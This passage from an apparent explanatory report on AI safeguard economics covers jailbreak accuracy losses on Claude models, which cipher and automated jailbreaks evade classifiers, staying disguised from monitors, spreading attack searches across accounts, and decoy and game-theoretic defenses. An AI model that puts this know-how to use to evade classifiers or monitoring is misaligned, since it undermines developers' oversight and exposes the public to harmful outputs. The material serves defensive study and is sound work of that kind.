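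The comparison is imperfect in other ways. The separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. They also changed the questions and the rewards for red-teamers before testing the third system. They did not measure the accuracy of the model's answers under the jailbreaks that still worked, so it is unknown whether the new classifiers forced attackers to accept worse answers or only made successful attacks rarer.

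The first exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the system it replaced. The last system in the table needs only 3.5% as much as that older system, because it screens all traffic with a probe, a small calculation on the internal numbers that the protected model produces as it works. The exchange classifiers were smaller than the models they protected, so a model could decode a disguise that was too hard for its classifier. A probe may help catch these disguises because it uses the protected model's own processing. In tests, the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

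### Smaller losses on more capable models

Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss on one model. Zhu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of them used ciphers. A determined attacker would also experiment with how to ask, so the team tried each jailbreak with ten different prompts, such as one that requests step-by-step reasoning, and kept the best score. They calculated the loss as

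relative loss = 1 − (best accuracy with the jailbreak / best accuracy without it)

This measure counts every question in the test, including any the model fails to answer, so it differs slightly from the jailbreak tax of Nikolić and colleagues.

Averaged over jailbreaks and tests, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the most capable of the five models, lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. The published accuracies imply losses of about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and, without the extra thinking, 11% for Opus 4.6.

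The next table shows the least and most capable configurations. The second column gives the average number of points that models gained by reasoning before they answered. Zhu and colleagues used this gain to judge how much reasoning a test demands.

| Test | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5: normal, jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking: normal, jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
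| WMDP (biology knowledge) | 1 | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 7 | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT (virology) | 7 | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios (planning genetic experiments) | 17 | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 25 | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |

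Almost two-thirds of the 7.7% comes from one test, CloningScenarios. On the other four, Opus 4.6 lost an average of only 3.5%. Every normal score on CloningScenarios is a multiple of 1/33, so the test seems to have only 33 questions, and each one changes a score by three points.

Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its accuracy on every test, whether or not the test needed much reasoning. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its trouble with ciphers, since a model that can't read the question will do badly on any test. In transcripts from three of the models, they found that a model's success at decoding a jailbreak strongly predicted its accuracy, and that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

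More capable models usually got past this stage, and they tended to lose more accuracy on tests that need reasoning. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP. Jailbreaks that added more tokens also reduced accuracy more, which fits the experiments with long inputs. Zhu and colleagues consider the link to reasoning only suggestive, because there were just five tests and they differ in many other ways.

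A defender should also consider how capable the jailbroken model is. On all five tests, jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. An attacker who can choose between models may therefore do better with a jailbroken strong model than with a weaker one that answers freely.

### A larger loss on longer tasks

Small losses can build up when a task has many steps. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time and cannot correct a mistake later. It completes the whole task about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy on each step by 5%, to about 90%, it completes the task only 36% of the time. A 5% loss on each step has become a 40% loss on the task. (These numbers are invented.)

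Zhu and colleagues did a preliminary test of such tasks. A version of Opus 4.6 without safety training worked as an agent on open-ended biology problems, searching the web and handing parts of the work to other copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Across nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, compared with 8–15% on the question-and-answer tests.

The agent also had a stricter requirement, which was to stay in cipher throughout the task. The team added this because the agent had at first decoded its instructions once and done everything else in plain language, which an outside monitor would have noticed. The agent complied only partly, keeping between 27.5% and 76.5% of its turns in cipher depending on the jailbreak. Full compliance might have reduced accuracy further, while an attack designed for agents might reduce it less. The experiment doesn't show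 how much of the accuracy loss came from the length of the task and how much from the effort of staying disguised, although most of the jailbreaks without ciphers also caused large losses.

The same issue affects the 7.7% figure. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the prompt that most often gave the best score told the model to write out the hidden question in plain language before answering. If the question were harmful, an exchange classifier could read that text. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy separately from evasion and acknowledge that most of their jailbreaks do not defeat current classifiers. An attacker who had to keep the whole exchange disguised could lose much more than 7.7%.

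### Why the studies disagree about capability

Zhu and colleagues concluded that more capable models have a lower jailbreak tax, while Nikolić and colleagues concluded that they do not. The studies differ enough that both findings could be correct.

The Llama models cover a narrow range of ability on the tests that Nikolić and colleagues used. Llama 3.1 8B normally solves 82.1% of the school mathematics problems, the 70B version 93.9% and the 405B version 95.1%, so there was little difference in capability between the two larger models to affect the tax. On the much harder GPQA Diamond, the Claude models range from 64.6% to 92.4%. The Claude models also come from several generations, while the three Llama models belong to one. A newer model may have learned to decode and reason in ways that a larger model of the same generation has not.

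The attacks differ even more. Nikolić and colleagues found the largest losses when another language model rewrote the request. If the rewriting removes or changes a fact, the target model can't recover it, however capable it is. Zhu and colleagues used no such attacks. All 28 of their jailbreaks follow fixed templates, and most use ciphers that preserve the whole question for any model able to decode it. More capable models decode better, so they lose less.

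Keeping the best of ten prompts also favors capable models. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when asked for the answer directly, while the strongest models most often did best when told to decode first. If the team had used one fixed prompt, it would have understated what jailbroken models can do by several points for most jailbreaks. The team used the same procedure for the scores without a jailbreak, where there is nothing to decode, so a prompt that helps with decoding matters less.

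The two studies roughly agree on the weaker Claude models. Nikolić and colleagues measured losses of up to 26% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Zhu and colleagues measured an average loss of 33.1% on Haiku 4.5. Testing the rewriting attacks on recent Claude models, or the ciphers on several generations of Llama, could settle the remaining disagreement.

### Evidence from other model families

Zhu and colleagues expect their trend to hold for other companies' models and call for somebody to test it. There does not seem to be a published replication yet. The experiments on harmless problems cover more families, though they measure only some of the causes of the loss. These are Rodionov and colleagues' results on GPQA Diamond with and without a long passage of Shakespeare:

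| Model | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6% | 89.6% | −16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% | 82.1% | −44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% | 82.6% | −44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% | 78.0% | −31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% | 57.6% | −66% |

The model with the highest normal accuracy lost nothing, and gpt-oss-120b, which had the lowest, lost the most. This fits the trend in the Claude models. But the other three models lost only a few points each, so most of the pattern comes from gpt-oss-120b, which may have a particular weakness with long inputs.

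Borah and colleagues also found that models that reason before answering generally lost less accuracy. Most of them lost 20–30% on the rewritten puzzles, while general-purpose models lost about 45–50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, a reasoning model that lost more than 40%. A designer protecting a model from another family therefore has some reason to expect the same trend, but not losses of the same size.

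### Is the loss built into evasion?

The averages in these studies describe typical jailbreaks, but the tradeoff curve depends on the best jailbreak. If evading a classifier always made the model's answers worse, even the best jailbreak would lower their quality.

Some evidence points to a built-in tradeoff between evading a classifier and getting accurate answers. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, several complicated ciphers evaded Anthropic's classifier 52–92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. Simpler ciphers are easier for both the model and the classifier to read.

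Most of the evidence suggests otherwise. Many of the 28 jailbreaks hardly ever evaded the classifier, and some of those reduced accuracy as much as the ones that worked. One handmade jailbreak that used no cipher evaded the classifier 84% of the time on two of the three models with this protection, and reduced accuracy by 10–14%. The strongest automated attack evaded it 92–100% of the time on all three and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

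The earlier studies also include attacks that barely degraded the model's answers, though these are less conclusive. Two of the attacks that caused almost no degradation in the experiments of Nikolić and colleagues require control over the model's standing instructions or its training, which ordinary users of a commercial model don't have. Ordinary users can carry out a third, many-shot jailbreaking, which also caused little degradation, but it got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one test. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker who tried all 37 of their jailbreaks on each request and kept the best answer would almost always get a nearly perfect score, but monitoring across requests might reveal the repeated attempts.

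The large accuracy losses therefore seem to be mostly a side effect of clumsy attacks, at least for single questions and the classifiers tested so far. Attackers facing the industrial detectors that Urbina and colleagues studied have to do less damage to avoid detection, because the detectors measure the error in a false reading, and that same error causes the damage. A jailbreak classifier instead measures how harmful a conversation looks, so an attacker who can change how it looks without making the question harder to read need not lose any accuracy.

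If a classifier could understand everything the model can, any disguise that hid a question from the classifier would also confuse the model and degrade its answer. Exchange classifiers bring a defense closer to this by giving the classifier the same conversation as the model, and probes do so by using the model's internal activations. But a classifier that understands a conversation can still be tricked into the wrong verdict, and such an attack leaves the question intact for the model to answer.

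Developers sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Zhu and colleagues advise them not to assume that a jailbreak will make the model less capable unless somebody has measured the loss for that particular model, jailbreak and task. By that standard, even the 40% loss on agentic tasks would so far add little to a safety case, because nobody has tested it against an attack designed for agents.

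## Making trial and error costly

Some jailbreaks barely reduce the quality of a model's answers, but attackers have to find them, usually by trying many that fail. Malware authors search for evasive versions in the same way. A defender can make this search riskier by penalizing failed attempts, which raises *qL*, the attacker's expected loss from getting caught.

### Testing where the defender can watch

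If an antivirus program does all its work on the user's computer, attackers can install a copy and test against it in private. According to Microsoft, attackers historically adjusted each new version of their malware until antivirus products missed it, and only then started the campaign. Underground services sold help with the testing. Antivirus companies had to catch up after the malware was spreading.

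Microsoft now runs much of its malware detection on its own servers. When the program on a user's computer encounters a new file, it sends a description of the file to the servers for a verdict. To test malware against the server checks, an attacker has to stay connected, which sends Microsoft a description of the malware before the campaign begins. An attacker who disconnects the test machine learns only how the local checks respond, and has to release the malware without knowing whether the servers will detect it.

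Attackers who know all this still face the same choice, so the dilemma doesn't depend on secrecy. But the defender has to notice the tests. This is hard because descriptions of test files arrive mixed in with those from a huge number of ordinary computers, and a version that the detector misses looks like a harmless file. The failed versions that came before it are the better clue. Microsoft gives no figure for how many campaigns it has stopped this way.

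### What a flagged query costs

Researchers usually judge an automated search by how many queries it needs. In Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, the objection to this measure is that some queries cost an attacker far more than others. A social network hardly notices a user who uploads a hundred holiday photographs, but it may suspend one who uploads ten pictures that its filter flags. They propose counting the cost as

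cost = (all queries × *c*₀) + (flagged queries × *c*₁)

where *c*₀ is the small cost of any query and *c*₁ is the additional cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they guessed that one account could make at least a thousand to ten thousand times as many ordinary queries as flagged ones.

Some existing attacks alter an image slightly until a classifier mislabels it, using only the classifier's decisions as feedback. In tests of these attacks on a standard image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries would have been flagged. Even the attack with the fewest flagged queries needed 244 for a typical image, enough to lose many accounts on a site that bans people after ten flagged queries.

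When Debenedetti and colleagues changed the attacks to avoid flags, the number of flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but the attacks made more queries overall. For attacks that limit the change to any single pixel, the revised version cut flagged queries by more than half and made two to three times as many queries in total. For attacks that limit the overall change to the image, the version with the fewest flags cut them by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries.

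Some flagged queries could be avoided without making more unflagged ones. One revised attack made 44% fewer flagged queries than the original and 8% fewer unflagged ones. The original's designers had never tried to avoid flags, so its high flag count was weak evidence of how many flags an attacker needs.

The team also attacked a commercial detector of adult images. The images that evaded it were visibly altered but kept their content, so they lost little of their value to the attacker.

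| | Original attack | Attack revised to avoid flags |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 225 | 311 |
| Flagged queries | 172 | 79 |
| Accounts needed, at seven flags each | 25 | 12 |

The last row is a calculation. The operator sells the detector to customers who expect to submit adult images, so the operator has no reason to ban anyone for submitting them. The limit of seven comes from Meta's rules, which impose a one-day restriction for the seventh violation and longer restrictions or loss of the account for later ones.

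### Account losses per successful attack

To see what such losses mean in money, suppose a search takes *N* queries to find one attack that works. The defense flags a share *s* of them and closes an account after *k* flags. If a new account costs *a*, the attacker should expect to lose

accounts lost = *N* × *s* / *k*

money lost = *a* × *N* × *s* / *k*

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They assume 1,000 queries per success and a ban after five flags.

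| Share of queries flagged | Accounts lost per success | Loss at $0.10 per account | Loss at $10 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 10% | 20 | $2 | $200 |

If a successful attack is worth $500, the search is unprofitable only when accounts are expensive and flags are frequent. If accounts cost ten cents each, the attacker would lose only $20 even if the defender flagged every query. Some unverified accounts have sold for less than that, so bans alone may do little.

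The lower row also understates the attacker's likely losses because it keeps *N* at 1,000, and avoiding flags usually takes more queries. An attacker who needed 5,000 queries at a 10% flag rate would again lose 100 accounts. In the test on the commercial detector, however, the share of flagged queries fell from 76% to 25% while total queries rose by only 38%, so avoiding flags did reduce the total number of flagged queries.

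An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, pays for the search once and can reuse the jailbreak until the developer fixes the weakness. If the search costs $1,000 and the attacker uses the jailbreak a thousand times, the search costs a dollar per use. A defender who quickly recognizes and blocks a new jailbreak limits how often it can be used, which raises the cost per use even if the defender flags no more attempts during the search.

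### Monitoring across requests

An attacker who avoids flags by making more ordinary queries may run into limits on those too. In *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2026) criticize earlier flag-avoiding attacks for treating unflagged queries as free. One of those attacks makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X (formerly Twitter), an attacker might lose ten accounts after 100 flags. But an account can post only 2,400 times a day, so Salmani and colleagues estimate that the million unflagged queries would use up about 400 more accounts.

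This assumes that the attacker opens a new account each time they reach the daily limit. A patient attacker could instead wait until the next day, and could then make the million queries with ten accounts in about six weeks. The limit on ordinary queries still helps the defender, because it forces the attacker to either use more accounts or take more time.

Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that account for the cost of both flagged and unflagged queries. For the same total cost, these attacks changed the image by up to 40% less in some settings. They improved on ordinary attacks only slightly when a flagged query cost two or five times as much as an unflagged one, but substantially when it cost a hundred or a thousand times as much. They also beat the earlier flag-avoiding attacks when only flagged queries counted. A defender who estimates account losses using attacks designed before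 these penalties existed will probably overestimate those losses.

Counting flags is the simplest way to connect requests. A defender can also look for long runs of similar inputs, whether or not the classifier flags any of them. Debenedetti and colleagues cite two such systems for image classifiers and say their attacks were not designed to evade them. Attacks that replace each flagged query with hundreds of unflagged ones give this kind of monitoring more inputs to compare.

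Attackers also use trial and error against language models. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated search for jailbreaks. The search, run from accounts exempt from bans, set off many flags, and the institute advises developers to monitor for suspicious patterns across requests.

If the monitor examines each account separately, an attacker can spread the search over many accounts so that each account has only a short record. To detect the search, the defender then has to link the accounts, for example by payment details or similar requests.

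### Decoys that waste effort

An attacker who is banned or blocked learns that the attempt failed. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) gives this as a reason not to simply block crawlers that ignore a site's rules. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found that crawler operators change their methods when they notice a block. It uses a decoy instead, which looks valuable to an attacker but isn't.

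When Cloudflare suspects a crawler, it adds hidden links that lead to a maze of AI-generated pages about real scientific facts unrelated to the site. The crawler spends its time downloading these pages instead of the site's own content. Cloudflare generates and stores the pages in advance, so serving one takes little work.

The maze also helps Cloudflare identify crawlers. People can't see the links, and Cloudflare reasons that no human would go "four links deep into a maze of AI-generated nonsense", so it uses the record of visitors who do to train its bot detectors. This record is probably more useful to Cloudflare than the effort crawlers waste, since downloading one more page takes a crawler almost no resources and Cloudflare reports no measurement of what its targets lost. Cloudflare acknowledges that bots have learned to spot simple traps with hidden links, so it wants to build networks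 of pages that are harder to recognize.

Decoys waste more of an attacker's effort when they take more work to check. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that search a program's source code for security flaws. In 300 recorded runs, checking a suspected flaw cost about 11 times as much as suspecting one, and checking took up 74% of the agents' time. The agents could not check everything, so each false lead they followed left less time for real flaws.

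The team's system, RedHerring, adds code that looks like a known type of flaw but can never do harm. In one version, the defender multiplies two large secret primes to get a number *N* and publishes *N* with a second number *A*. The dangerous-looking code runs only if the program receives an *x* for which

*x*² leaves the remainder *A* when divided by *N*

The defender chooses *A* so that no such *x* exists. Anyone who knows the two primes can check this quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm it from *N* and *A* alone. The decoy follows Kerckhoffs's principle, with the primes as the key.

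Across 33 open-source projects and five models, agents with a fixed budget found 38.7–60.4% fewer real flaws when the code contained decoys. In another test, agents received a warning that decoys might be present. They changed how they searched but still found 37.2% fewer real flaws than agents given the same warning but code without decoys.

RedHerring is a good example of an imposed tradeoff because an agent that suspects a decoy can either keep checking and waste its budget, or skip all code of that kind and miss the real flaws in similar code. But it delays the discovery of flaws without removing them, and an attacker with a larger budget can check more leads. Honest researchers who search public code for flaws to report would also waste effort, unless the defender told them which code to ignore.

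### False signs of success

Some decoys are meant to end an attacker's search early. Many automated jailbreak tools send a request, score the model's answer and use the score to improve the next attempt. If the model refuses, the tool keeps trying. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes ProAct, a system that replaces the refusal with a harmless answer that looks like a successful jailbreak. A separate model checks that the answer is convincing. If the attacker's tool scores it as a success, the search stops.

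In tests with four attack tools and six models, ProAct cut the share of successful attacks by up to 94 percentage points. The average reduction ranged from 11 points for GPT-5 mini, which already resisted most of the attacks, to 61 points for a small Qwen model. A tool that builds up its request over a conversation was much harder to stop. On one set of harmful requests, ProAct reduced that tool's success rate against the Qwen model only from 97% to 78%.

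ProAct can end an attacker's search by catching one dangerous attempt, while an ordinary filter has to catch them all. This helps explain why ProAct works well alongside other defenses. When a filter screened GPT-4.1 mini's answers, the conversational tool succeeded on 8–26% of requests. Adding ProAct lowered this to 0–2%.

Zhao and colleagues got these results by running existing tools with their original settings, and those tools weren't designed to check for fake successes. People who want to use an answer will eventually discover that it is worthless. If they then resume the search, the decoy has delayed them but hasn't protected the model. Its lasting effect depends on how much effort it takes to tell a real answer from a fake one, which may be a lot for a complicated laboratory procedure and very little for a phishing email.

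In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to keep the attacker talking by answering suspicious requests with vague replies that seem to make progress but contain nothing usable. They report that attacks succeeded 69% less often on average than against earlier defenses, that their measure of the attacker's resource use rose by 149%, and that the system held up against an attacker who adapted to it. But the defender has to generate an answer to every additional message, so a longer conversation helps the defender only if it uses more of the attacker's resources than the defender's. That might not be the case when a program, rather than a person, is writing the attacker's messages.

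### Trapdoors in image classifiers

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, trained image classifiers to have a deliberate weakness, called a trapdoor, that acts as a decoy. An attacker's program searches for the easiest change that makes the classifier mislabel an image, so it tends to find the trapdoor before any natural weakness. The defender has already recorded the pattern of activity that the trapdoor produces inside the classifier, and rejects images that produce a similar pattern.

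With a trapdoor for every label, the defense caught at least 94% of altered images from each of six standard attacks, while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1% at most. In tests, the defense also withstood several attackers who knew about trapdoors.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google, then offered to test the honeypot defense. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reports that the detection rate of the basic version fell to zero, even with the detector set to flag 10% of ordinary images. Carlini finished the work two and a half hours after first reading the code, and could also break the defense without being told the pattern that the detector looked for.

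Shan and colleagues responded by adding more trapdoors and comparing only a random sample of the internal activity. In their tests on handwritten digits, which they called preliminary, this reduced the success rate of Carlini's attacks from as much as 90% to about 40%. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) later attacked a version with random sampling in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They succeeded every time at a 5% false positive rate, whereas the defense's designers had reported a 2% success rate for attackers.

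The trapdoors gave attackers something easy to find but did not remove the classifier's other weaknesses. Attackers who deliberately avoided the trapdoors could still exploit those weaknesses with little extra effort. By contrast, an agent that avoids everything resembling a RedHerring decoy also misses real flaws. Attackers with their own copy of the trapdoored classifier could also practice indefinitely without setting off an alarm anyone would see.

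### Searching somewhere else

Keeping a classifier on a server doesn't always stop attackers from testing inputs in private, because they may be able to train a copy from its answers. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that training the copy requires flagged inputs as well as harmless ones, so the attacker has to trigger some flags to build it. After that, the attacker can run any number of tests offline. Even ordinary queries can be enough to train an accurate copy, as with the digit classifier that Dziedzic and colleagues defended with proof of work.

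Attackers can also search against a different model, which raises no flags, and hope that the result transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. Transfer is unreliable, however, because the attacker has not fitted the result to the target. When Shan and colleagues altered images to fool a classifier without trapdoors, at most 3% of them fooled the version with trapdoors, apparently because the additional training had changed the classifier so much. An attacker with a thousand candidates might accept a 3% success rate, but would have to submit them to the real system to find out which ones work.

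A designer needs to know how closely the protected model resembles models that attackers can run themselves. If a company uses a freely downloadable classifier unmodified, attackers can do all their trial and error offline, and account bans will hardly affect them.

### Honest users who set off flags

A false positive usually blocks one request from an honest user. When flags add up to a ban, false positives can lose that user the whole account. Suppose, for illustration, that five flags trigger a ban, an honest person makes 50 requests a day, and the classifier wrongly flags one request in a thousand. That person collects a flag every 20 days on average and is banned after about 100 days. If old flags never expire, the defender will eventually ban nearly every regular user.

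If flags expire after a week, the same person has an average of 0.35 active flags. If flags arrive independently, the chance of collecting five in a given week is about 3 in 100,000, or about 30 wrongful bans a week per million users. But mistakes tend to cluster. A virologist or a security researcher may spend a week asking the kind of question the classifier misjudges, and could lose the account on the first day.

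Expiry also helps careful attackers. An attacker who has 10% of their queries flagged could stop at four flags a week and never lose an account. A search of 1,000 queries would then take about 25 weeks with one account, or one week with 25 accounts. A defender can reduce the harm to honest users by having a person review each account before closing it, though this costs money and gives the reviewer access to private conversations.

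Decoys can harm honest users in ways that are harder to notice than a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that ProAct, which responds to a model's refusal, did not change scores on a standard test of following instructions. But that test contains few requests that a model would refuse, so the result is weak evidence about people whose legitimate questions the model wrongly rejects. After a refusal, these people at least know to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. With a decoy, they get a useless answer that looks real, and they may not know that anything went wrong.

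## Choosing how strict to be when the attacker will respond

A stricter detector catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. A designer can compare settings by testing each one on past attacks, but attackers may behave differently once the setting changes. Game theory studies situations like this, where each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other player does. In an equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing alone. Equilibrium is the usual way to analyze players who choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice first, and the other sees it and responds. A website commits first when it sets fixed suspension rules and lets users discover them.

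### A filter that expects the spammer's disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game. In the simplest version, a spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses one point for each innocent word added to it. The spammer's best response to an ordinary filter is to add the fewest words that will get the message through, or none if those words would lose more points than the message would gain.

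Their new filter accounts for this response in advance. When a message arrives, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into exactly this one. A message that looks harmless can then count as suspicious because it is the easiest disguise for a common kind of spam.

The team tested the filter on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They varied the penalty for blocking a legitimate message and kept the penalty for missing a spam message at 1. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through.

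| Cost of blocking a legitimate message | Ordinary filter, no disguise | Ordinary filter, words added | New filter, words added | New filter, words replaced by synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94 | 481 | 93 | 164 |
| 100 | 124 | 481 | 123 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 481 | 164 | 229 |

Adding words to spam completely defeated the ordinary filter but gained the spammer nothing against the new one. The new filter also blocked no legitimate messages in this test, while the ordinary filter blocked one or two. Spammers rarely send undisguised spam when disguising it is easy, so a legitimate message that resembles undisguised spam becomes less suspicious.

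These results depend on the filter correctly predicting how the spammer will disguise a message. The simulated spammer knows the ordinary filter perfectly and doesn't suspect that a new one has replaced it. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Overestimating an attacker is usually safer than underestimating one, but this filter checks for the words a perfectly informed spammer would choose, and a spammer who knows less may choose different ones.

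A spammer can also respond to the new filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, the two never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Innocent words that spammers overused in one round looked suspicious in the next, so spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and spammers went back to them.

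### When a weaker attack pays better

Attackers can also respond by attacking less aggressively. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, modeled an attacker who chooses among attacks with different rewards and pays a fixed penalty if detected. The attacker's average payoff is

payoff = *R* − *qL*

where *R* is the reward, *q* is the chance of detection and *L* is the penalty. This is the earlier profit formula without the cost of the attempt, except that the attacker keeps the reward even when detected. That fits a malicious phone app that has already made money by the time the app store removes it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also pays for every false alarm.

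Suppose an attacker can choose between two attacks. A mild one earns 4, and the defender never flags it. A strong one earns 10 but brings a penalty if the defender flags it.

| Share of strong attacks flagged | Strong attack, penalty of 8 | Strong attack, penalty of 5 | Mild attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 50% | 6 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 6.25 | 4 |
| 100% | 2 | 5 | 4 |

With a penalty of 8, the attacker does better with the mild attack once the defender flags more than 75% of strong ones. The 75% is the extra reward from the strong attack divided by the penalty, or (10 − 4)/8. If the penalty is below 6, even flagging every strong attack won't deter the attacker, because the strong attack still yields more than the mild attack's 4. In simulations by Dritsoula and colleagues, attackers facing a relatively small penalty likewise attacked at full strength even though the defender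 always caught them.

The defender in this example can cut the harm per attack from 10 to 4 without ever blocking an attack. The harm can't fall below 4 because the attacker can always use the mild attack. A defender who can tolerate mild attacks, such as a shop that loses a little to coupon abuse, may be satisfied with that. If even a mild attack would be a disaster, the defender has to block it.

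Blocking attacks also makes deterrence easier. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fit spam, because a spammer earns nothing from a message that the filter stops. If the defender takes away the reward of 10 as well as imposing the penalty of 8, flagging a third of strong attacks makes the mild attack equally attractive. Without the penalty, the defender has to flag 60% of them. When attackers have little to lose from being caught, the defender should therefore try to stop attacks before they pay off.

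### Why the threshold can be random

Flagging 75% of strong attacks means treating identical behavior differently at random. The defender randomizes because neither always flagging nor never flagging is stable when both sides choose at the same time.

In another example with invented numbers, 20 of a website's 100 visitors are attackers and 80 are honest. Eight of the honest visitors happen to behave like strong attackers. The defender loses 4 points for each false alarm and gains 8 for each attacker caught, because catching one prevents future attacks. Flagging everyone who looks like a strong attacker loses 32 points in false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if more than four attackers use the strong attack.

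If the defender always flags, all 20 attackers switch to the mild attack, and the defender flags only honest visitors. The defender then does best to stop flagging, after which the attackers go back to the strong attack. The cycle stops only if four attackers use the strong attack and the defender flags it 75% of the time, because neither side can then gain by changing alone.

With more than two attacks, the defender can choose a threshold at random. Suppose there is also a medium attack that earns 7, and the penalty is still 8. The defender flags both the medium and the strong attack with probability 3/8, only the strong one with probability 3/8, and nothing with probability 2/8. On average, the medium attack then earns 7 − (3/8 × 8) = 4 and the strong one earns 10 − (6/8 × 8) = 4, so neither earns more than the mild one.

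Dritsoula and colleagues proved that a defender in their game loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward. At equilibrium, the defender picks a threshold at random, and the probability of picking most thresholds equals the increase in reward at that threshold divided by the penalty for being caught. In one simulation, an attacker could hit a server up to 100 times, each hit earned 1, and the penalty was 120, so the defender picked most of the thresholds in use with probability 1/120. The attackers mostly imitated honest users, but only those whose behavior would bring an attacker a high reward.

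Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, doubt that real players would reach such a balance or stay in it. If the defender's flagging rate falls from 75% to 74%, every attacker's best response is the strong attack, and if it rises to 76%, their best response is the mild one.

### Committing in advance

A defender who can commit first doesn't need to find this balance, and for them it matters less whether catching an attacker brings any benefit of its own. Suppose the defender gains nothing from catching an attacker, perhaps because the attacker can easily open another account, but the attacker still loses 8. By the time the defender decides whether to flag a strong attack, the harm has happened, so flagging only adds false alarms. A defender who decided case by case would never flag, and attackers who understood this would always use the strong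 attack.

Committing to a rate in advance changes what the attackers do. These are the costs for the same 100 visitors:

| Share of strong-looking visits flagged | Attack chosen | Harm from 20 attackers | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Strong | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 70% | Strong | 200 | 22 | 222 |
| 76% | Mild | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| 100% | Mild | 80 | 32 | 112 |

The worst policy is to flag 70%, because honest visitors face almost as many false alarms as at 76% but no attacker changes behavior. A designer who raised the rate gradually and measured the harm at each step would see no benefit up to 75%, and might give up just before the benefit appeared.

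Committing to a policy works only if attackers believe the defender will follow it. They have to learn roughly how often the defender flags strong attacks, either from what the defender publishes or from experience. The defender can reveal this rate without revealing which visits it will flag. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the policy can be public as long as the random draw stays secret.

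Committing doesn't always help. In the model that Dritsoula and colleagues used, the defender gains as much from catching an attacker as the attacker loses. Under that assumption, the defender's total cost for these 100 visitors would be 104 at the equilibrium and practically the same after committing to just over 75%. Committing helps most when punishing attackers is useful mainly as a deterrent.

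### When the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoff

So far the defender has known exactly what each attack earns and costs. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) model a defender who faces several types of attacker without knowing which type is behind an attack. The defender knows only how common each type is and what it gains or loses. The paper also drops the assumption that attackers keep the reward when detected.

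To hold an attacker's average earnings to *G*, the defender has to flag an attack with probability

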